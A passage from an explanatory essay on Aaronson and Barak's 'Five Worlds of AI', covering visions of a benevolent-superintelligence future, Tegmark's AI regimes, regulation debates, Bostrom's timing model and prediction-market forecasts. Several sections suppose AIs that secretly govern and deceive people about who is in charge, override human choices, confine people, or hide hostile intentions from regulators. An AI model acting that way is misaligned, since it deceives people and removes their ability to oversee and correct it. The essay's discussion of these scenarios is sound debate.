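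Aaronson and Rosen both point to family as something people would still have, but AI may undermine even that. Lederman describes an argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* that a robot would be more patient with your child than you are, so insisting on raising the child yourself would be selfish. Lederman isn't sure, and thinks the value of caring for each other might outweigh our doing it worse. That is plausible for changing nappies, but less so where better care would change how the child turns out. An AI that forbids people to harm each other would also have to decide whether a worse upbringing than a robot could provide counts as harm.

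Mathematicians have already experienced some of this. In the May post, Aaronson describes graduate students coming to his office, morose, after an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture about points one unit apart. He wondered whether mathematicians would be left with choosing interesting questions and understanding the AI's answers, and could not say whether to hope for that or dread it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives a practical reason to keep human understanding central: people who understand the new ideas can use them. He adds that this reason doesn't apply to anyone content to let AI do the understanding and applying too. In Singularia it would no longer apply to anyone, and people would study mathematics only because they valued understanding it. Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, would rather mathematicians ask what they want to happen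 to mathematics than what will happen to it, because the second question makes them spectators. A benevolent AI could leave that choice to them, though it would also be able to take it back.

### What stays special about people

In early 2024, two years before the 2050 talk, Aaronson gave a less deflating answer in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk about what people are still for if AI goes right. He noticed that he never wanted to frame anything an AI had made for him, because he could get a thousand equally good versions by refreshing the page. A person who says "this is my book" has committed herself to it, since she won't live long enough to write all the others. He suspects that frailty and mortality will remain the main source of human specialness after the other sources have gone.

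He then proposes teaching AIs a "new religion" whose first commandment is to value minds that nobody can copy or back up. AIs should not destroy or enslave such minds, or digitize them against their will. They should give each mind as much autonomy as possible and defer to its wishes, because it gets only one chance. This makes the word "benevolent" somewhat more specific. An AI that lets people decide whenever possible is closer to a servant than to the god of the 2050 talk, although it might still need that god's prohibitions to stop people from overriding each other's wishes.

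The two talks also conflict. Long life is one of the prayers the AI god answers, but people who lived for thousands of years would lose much of the scarcity that was supposed to make their choices matter. Aaronson has a partial reply based on the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. If a person's identity depends on the molecular details of her brain, no technology could duplicate her, however long she lived. But if it depends only on which neurons fire and how they connect, she could be copied despite the theorem. Nobody knows which is true, and Aaronson admits that being special wouldn't protect people from an AI that doesn't care about it.

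### Living as pets

The commenter fred described a future in which AI succeeds and humanity fizzles. Food and healthcare are free, but few people bother learning to write essays when an AI can write one in five seconds, and most eventually become illiterate. He compared this to wolves turning into chihuahuas. From the dogs' perspective, they managed to align a much smarter species with their interests.

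Aaronson said this insight "wins the thread". He imagined his future AI master filling his food bowl, walking him through virtual worlds, and giving him quantum complexity problems of just the right difficulty, whose solutions he could proudly bring back between his teeth. Bystander, who had dismissed Singularia as a free lunch, was less amused and wanted humankind to split into separate species, so that those who would rather be wolves could live apart. The 2050 singleton might allow that if those who left never built their own AI.

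Fred's prediction about skills may be too gloomy. Lederman observes that chess has never been more popular, decades after a computer beat the world champion. But people choose to play chess, whereas most people learn to read because they have to, and fred worries about what happens when nobody has to. Another commenter, Primer, extended the comparison with dogs to cows and chickens, which humans also feed and breed in large numbers. An AI could likewise keep humans fed and numerous without being good to any of us.

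### Whose good counts

Isaac Grosof and Tyson both doubted that what happens to humans should decide whether a future is good. Grosof would accept flourishing machines in place of people. Tyson feared that an AI might care about us as we care about chickens, and pointed out that an AI with a respectable morality might prefer whales or elephants as our successors, given how many species we have driven extinct. He wanted a standard by which an impartial judge could find Singularia good, and good for humans as well.

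His suggestion was a version of the golden rule: treat beings less intelligent than you as you would want more intelligent beings to treat you. A superintelligence, *S*, has a selfish reason to adopt this rule, because a still more intelligent mind, *J*, may one day appear. If *S* holds that lesser intelligence is grounds for destroying humans, *J* could destroy *S* on the same grounds. So *S* should want a morality in which its own value doesn't depend on being the most intelligent mind, and such a morality would probably protect us too. Tyson saw that this argument gives *S* little reason to actively help us thrive. The argument is also weaker if *S* is a singleton, because a singleton prevents any *J* from arising and so has much less to fear from the precedent.

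In the comments on Aaronson's *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, Tyson asked who would speak for hummingbirds, which have been around for some 22 million years. He thought a superintelligence could easily spare them, since it could do most of its work away from Earth, but he was more worried about people. Aaronson and Barak's definition doesn't mention other species, so a world that gave humans everything they wanted at other animals' expense would still count as Singularia. Aaronson's standard of valuing uncopyable minds might not allow that. When a reader objected that this standard gave bacteria and quantum computers the same inherent value as people, Aaronson answered that he meant unclonability closely combined with intelligent behaviour, which a whale would seem to have.

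### Near misses

Christopher used the name Suffocalypse for futures in which an AI keeps people alive but has slightly wrong values. It might, for example, keep them drugged in tiny cages. In his scenario, developers make an AI care about keeping humans alive, then test it before they have finished aligning it. He argued that training on human judgments narrows the AI's possible goals but still leaves millions, only some of which would lead to Singularia. The worst of the other outcomes are called s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

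The joke about Twitter is a mild example of this, because its AIs overrule the choice of adventures that people were promised. Christopher's AI that makes people box forever could have reached its policy by similar reasoning. The drugged people are harder to classify, because they have no unmet material needs and might say they were happy if asked. They can be excluded from Singularia only if benevolence includes respecting people's choices, a condition that is stated in the 2050 talk but only hinted at in the 2023 essay.

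### Tegmark's friendly regimes

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes the twelve futures in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Five of them describe different regimes that could be considered happy endings, or nearly so.

| Scenario | Who decides | Do people know? | Does it fit the essay's Singularia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | An AI, through strict rules | Yes, and most approve | Yes |
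| Protector god | An AI, by discreet intervention | Many doubt that it exists | Partly; open abundance would give it away |
| Libertarian utopia | Owners of property, both human and AI | Yes | Only if the AIs are also generous |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, who have abolished property | No ruling AI to know about | No; it has no superintelligence |
| Zookeeper | An AI | Yes, and they lament it | No, even if it feeds them well |

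The 2050 talk describes a benevolent dictator that also acts as Tegmark's gatekeeper, an AI that stops anyone from creating another superintelligence. The protector god helps people in secret because, as Shortform's *The Positive Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans* explains, they might find their lives meaningless if they knew that an all-powerful computer could give them anything. This secrecy preserves their sense of being needed, but it deceives them about who is in charge. The AI would also have to leave a good deal of suffering alone to avoid being discovered.

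In the libertarian utopia, property rights keep peace between humans and superintelligences but don't require the superintelligences to share what they own. In the egalitarian utopia, which Aaronson and Barak would presumably call Futurama, everyone has a guaranteed income and, according to Innovation Vista's summary of the book, no incentive to build a superintelligence.

Innovation Vista also counts the zookeeper as a friendly AI, along with the dictator and the protector god, so it uses "friendly" broadly. The zookeeper and the dictator both hold all the power, and differ mainly in whether people approve. Aaronson and Barak describe Singularia as a utopia, which fits the dictator but not the zookeeper. But an AI that could run either world could probably also change what people approve of.

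## What the scenario is used for: regulation and forecasts

If benevolent AIs will run things well whatever anyone does, governments have little left to decide. Aaronson and Barak come close to that conclusion at the end of their essay, where they work out what regulation each of the five worlds would need.

Regulation hardly matters in AI-Fizzle, but in Futurama its main purpose is to keep the world from turning into AI-Dystopia. Aaronson and Barak want to spread AI development more than restrict it, so they recommend antitrust law and open science to stop a few companies or governments from monopolizing the technology. Governments might still require trials before mass deployment, as they do for drugs, and developers might delay some releases, as security researchers delay publishing the details of a flaw. But Aaronson and Barak expect most of the effort to go into defeating malicious users,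 for example by using AI to protect computer systems from hackers, rather than into denying them access to AI. They compare AI to cryptography, which criminals can also use, but which most academic experts think it would do more harm than good to restrict for ordinary citizens.

In Paperclipalypse, Aaronson and Barak imagine that nearly anyone with a few billion dollars could build an AI that improves itself until it can destroy the world, without the exotic materials a nuclear weapon needs. Perhaps only a worldwide ban backed by military force, which Yudkowsky advocates, could prevent this. Ordinary regulation would delay the catastrophe by a few years at most, so Aaronson and Barak suggest concentrating on the other worlds, however likely Paperclipalypse is.

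"Five Worlds of AI" has only one sentence on regulation in Singularia. Aaronson and Barak write that if we knew we were headed there, regulation would presumably be superfluous, except perhaps to speed up AI development.

### Regulating without knowing the destination

No government could know whether it was in Singularia or Paperclipalypse, because the AIs in both are equally capable and hostile ones might hide their intentions. Beforehand, a regulator in either world might see AI that improves quickly and behaves well. Speeding up its development would be good policy in Singularia but fatal in Paperclipalypse.

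The advice also assumes that the world we end up in is fixed, although Aaronson and Barak say elsewhere that humanity can move between worlds. They allow that the AIs of Singularia may be kind because somebody designed them carefully. Careful design takes time, and a law that gave developers that time would help people reach Singularia. Regulation is superfluous only if the AIs' human origins are enough to make them kind. Eduardo Uchoa, a commenter, took the opposite view from the essay. He thought human happiness, or even survival, would depend on strong regulation in every world except AI-Fizzle.

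Jisk, who had defended Yudkowsky in the argument about random goals, thought the advice for Futurama was dangerous too. He was sure we were headed for Singularia or Paperclipalypse, which would make antitrust law and open science close to the worst possible policies. They would keep several companies or governments level with one another, each pushing forward to get an edge. Whoever first reached each new level of ability would have barely checked their system for bugs or deception. Jisk thought Microsoft and Google had already started such a race, and he wanted regulation that did the opposite of antitrust and openness.

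Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about AI's future can justify "literally opposite regulatory prescriptions". Because experts disagreed about which worlds were plausible, and probably wouldn't agree soon, he wanted governments to regulate slowly and cautiously. For now, he preferred to learn more and avoid immediate harms.

Waiting to regulate is reasonable if mistakes in regulation are harder to undo than mistakes in AI development. If Jisk is right about the race, it will continue while governments wait, so waiting is also a policy. But Jisk's alternative has a serious drawback too. It would leave advanced AI to a few organisations, which is how AI-Dystopia begins, and fewer people would have the AIs that Barak's defence against a hostile superintelligence relies on.

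Some readers looked for policies that would make sense in more than one world. One, dualmindblade, wanted a worldwide pause on increasing AI's capabilities, with governments monitoring large clusters of AI chips, along with full transparency and the public release of all intellectual property. This would provide the openness needed in Futurama without the race that Jisk feared, though dualmindblade did not expect the plan to happen. Tyson argued that even people who expect AI-Fizzle should want regulation, because nobody could prove that the fizzle was permanent, and a society that functions well now will be better prepared if AI progress resumes.

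Barak doubted that any of these arguments would decide the matter. He expected politicians to speed AI up when it made their economies more competitive and to stop it when it threatened jobs or entrenched interests. He thought discrimination and disinformation would be their second concern, and that everything else would matter much less to them.

### What a delay is worth

A commenter named Bruno objected to the essay's dismissal of a few years' delay. He thought it would be "a gigantic win", as it would be for a patient with a terminal illness, and would give children time to enjoy their childhood. He is surely right, and the delay would be worth even more if researchers used it to make the AIs safer. By contrast, another commenter, Matjaz Gams, thought people weren't clever enough to solve their problems alone, so the sooner they designed a superintelligence, the better civilization's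 chances of lasting.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a much more detailed case for speed. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they have 1,400, because medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching now therefore beats never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the probability that launching kills everyone at once. This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, the best plan in many versions of the model is to develop the technology quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for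 some months or a few years, because researchers make the fastest progress on safety once they have the real system to study.

Bostrom's argument supports part of what Aaronson and Barak say about speeding AI up, but it doesn't make regulation unnecessary. Companies in a race are unlikely to pause unless forced to. Bostrom also doesn't assume that anyone will know which world is coming. The safety tests in his model can usually identify a clearly terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one. The 97% figure covers only the interests of people alive today, and Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development underground or becoming a permanent ban, and says that his results do not by themselves imply any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed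 ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bruno and Bostrom disagree mainly because they have different worlds in mind. A year's delay gives nearly everyone another year of life if the world is headed for Paperclipalypse, but it deprives about 62 million people of the chance of a very long life if the world is headed for Singularia. The value of delay therefore depends on how likely each world is.

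### Forecasts of the five worlds

Aaronson and Barak declined to give probabilities, but their readers soon tried to supply some. Dan S, from the forecasting site Metaculus, suggested that Aaronson, Barak and Moshkovitz agree to hold a future vote on which world had come about, so that Metaculus users could forecast the result. Aaronson declined. Metaculus opened a question anyway, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which it plans to resolve on 1 January 2050.

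Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, has two markets on which of the five worlds will come about. Each share pays out if a particular world comes about, so its price serves as an estimate of that world's probability. Manifold's moderators will judge *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* in 2150. A user called tailcalled created *Which AI future will we get?* and intends to judge it personally, also in 2150.

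| Forecast | Date | People | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2025 | 230 | 11.8% | 27.1% | 24.7% | 20% | 16.5% |
| Manifold, moderators' market | April 2025 | 73 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43% | 7% |
| Manifold, moderators' market | December 2025 | 77 | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% |
| Manifold, tailcalled's market | September 2024 | 44 | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
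| Manifold, tailcalled's market | January 2025 | 51 | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% |
| Manifold, tailcalled's market | May 2025 | 69 | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% |

In October 2025 Metaculus's 245 forecasters put Futurama at 29.9%, AI-Dystopia at 26.3% and Singularia at 18.3%. A month later Singularia was at 19%. All these figures predate the AI proofs of 2026. In June 2026 tailcalled's market on Manifold was still open, with 117 traders.

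The figures can also be used to estimate how likely the AIs are to be kind if civilization does not recognizably continue. The estimate is Singularia's probability divided by the combined probability of Singularia and Paperclipalypse. It was 38 / (38 + 7), or 84%, in the moderators' market in December 2025, and 19 / (19 + 30), or 39%, in Tailcalled's market on the same site in May 2025. On Metaculus, it was 55% in July.

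Nearly all the difference between the two markets was about benevolence rather than capability. The combined probability of Singularia and Paperclipalypse was 50% in the moderators' market in April 2025 and 49% in tailcalled's a month later. The closeness of these figures deserves little weight, though, because the prices in both markets are unreliable.

### Why the forecasts carry little weight

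A small amount of trading can move these prices a lot. In January 2025 tailcalled's market had AI-Fizzle at 20%. After four more traders had joined and only 351 more mana had been traded, Manifold showed it at 0.7%. By May it was back up to 6%. It is hard to think of any AI news that would justify those swings. In the moderators' market, a single purchase of 2,000 mana made up about a fifth of all trading by the end of 2025.

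In a healthy market, traders would have closed the gap between the two prices for Singularia by profiting from it. In spring 2025 a trader could have bought a share in Singularia for 0.19 in tailcalled's market and a share against it for 0.57 in the moderators' market. If both judges reached the same verdict, one of the two shares would pay 1, for a profit of 0.24 on an outlay of 0.76. But the trader would have to wait until 2150, so the return is only about 0.2% a year. According to the moderators' market description, the date is too far off for profit-seeking bets. When a user there asked what the point of betting was, another answered that you might expect the perceived probability to rise. Anyone who trades for that reason is forecasting what other traders will think, and is forecasting AI only indirectly.

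The judging is another weakness. Tailcalled calls the market as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, and plans to use the market's prices to guide the verdict unless they seem mistaken or manipulated. If none of the five worlds fits, tailcalled will choose the closest, so an AI that kept people in a zoo would have to count as one of them, and traders can't be sure which. Someone in the moderators' market asked what would happen if there were several gods, some benevolent and some less so. A trader in tailcalled's market joked that after an AI-Dystopia the judge would be forced to declare Singularia. This is a real problem with settling the question by opinion, since a regime with total surveillance could well insist that everyone was living in paradise.

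Another problem with betting on these scenarios is collecting the winnings. Barak told Dan S that he admired his optimism but didn't have high hopes for Metaculus' survival if civilization didn't continue in a recognizable form. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, made the same point about money, asking what anyone could pay him that would be worth having after a Paperclipalypse.

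This could distort the 84% figure badly. Suppose traders think Singularia and Paperclipalypse are equally likely but value a payout after extinction at a tenth of a payout in Singularia. They will pay ten times as much for shares in Singularia, and the calculation will give 10/11, or 91%, when they believe 50%. Winnings may not be worth much in Singularia either, since everything there is free. Some traders evidently ignore what a payout would be worth to them, or Paperclipalypse could not have reached 30% in tailcalled's market, but nobody can tell from the price how many do.

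Metaculus has no trading, so it avoids the problem of prices, but its forecasts have also been inconsistent. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) presented the question as an experiment in forecasting something too complicated for a yes or no answer. A week after it opened, forecasters gave an 11% chance to Paperclipalypse, a scenario that seemed to require human extinction before 2050. Yet forecasters on a separate Metaculus question gave only a 1.5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Extinction before 2050 would also count as extinction by 2100, so the second figure should have been at least as high as the first. The blog's guess was that different people had answered the two questions.

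Individual experts' estimates are not much steadier. In the 2023 thread, Christopher said the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was roughly 50/50 on doom, and Aaronson replied that Christiano had recently said 20% at a panel. Christopher pointed out that these figures differ by only two bits of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds. By that measure, the two Manifold markets differ by about three bits on whether the AIs will be kind.

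A forecast would be more useful if it resolved sooner and on something measurable, such as economic output, which Barak suggested. He posted a plot of the derivative of the logarithm of world GDP, which is the economy's growth rate. At 3% a year an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in less than three. Barak set no thresholds, but if someone did, forecasters could be proved wrong within their lifetimes. The measure might still fail in Singularia, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If AIs gave everything away, measured output could fall even as people became much richer.

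### Whether the sorting helps anyone decide

Daniel Paleka, who had objected that the five worlds are misleadingly far apart, also thought they didn't help people make decisions, because they classify outcomes, and a person deciding what to do today doesn't yet know the outcome. He added that the essay has more variety among its good futures than its bad ones. The history of technology suggested to him that bad outcomes vary more, like the unhappy families in the opening of *Anna Karenina*, each unhappy in its own way.

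Paleka's criticism applies well to the advice on Singularia, which a government could follow only if it already knew how things would turn out. The criticism is weaker against the rest of the scheme. A government can check in advance whether AI still depends on people for chips and electricity, and the answer matters to the dispute over antitrust law and openness. The tree's distinctions between levels of capability are therefore of some use for decisions, but its distinction between kind and unkind AIs is of very little use.

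Daniel Reeves called the essay "a huge contribution to the debate" and used the tree to sort out his own views. This didn't settle what he should do, but it let anyone who disagreed with him see at which branch they differed. The blogger Sarah Constantin had persuaded him that AI-Fizzle was likelier than it looked, at least in the short term. If AI didn't fizzle, he had no idea whether civilization would recognizably continue. His intuition was that human-level AI would change everything, but he didn't trust it. If civilization did continue, he expected Futurama over AI-Dystopia. He found it hard to put the probability of Paperclipalypse much below 5% or 10%, and thought even 1% would be terrifying.

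New Scientist reported in 2023 that Aaronson and Barak wanted the essay to give AI researchers a common basis for discussing where the technology should end up and how governments should regulate it. The commenter matt had already used the five worlds to explain why two camps worried about AI kept talking past each other. Jisk and Aaronson avoided this problem and established in one comment each that the case for openness depends on which worlds are plausible, though they still disagreed about what governments should do.
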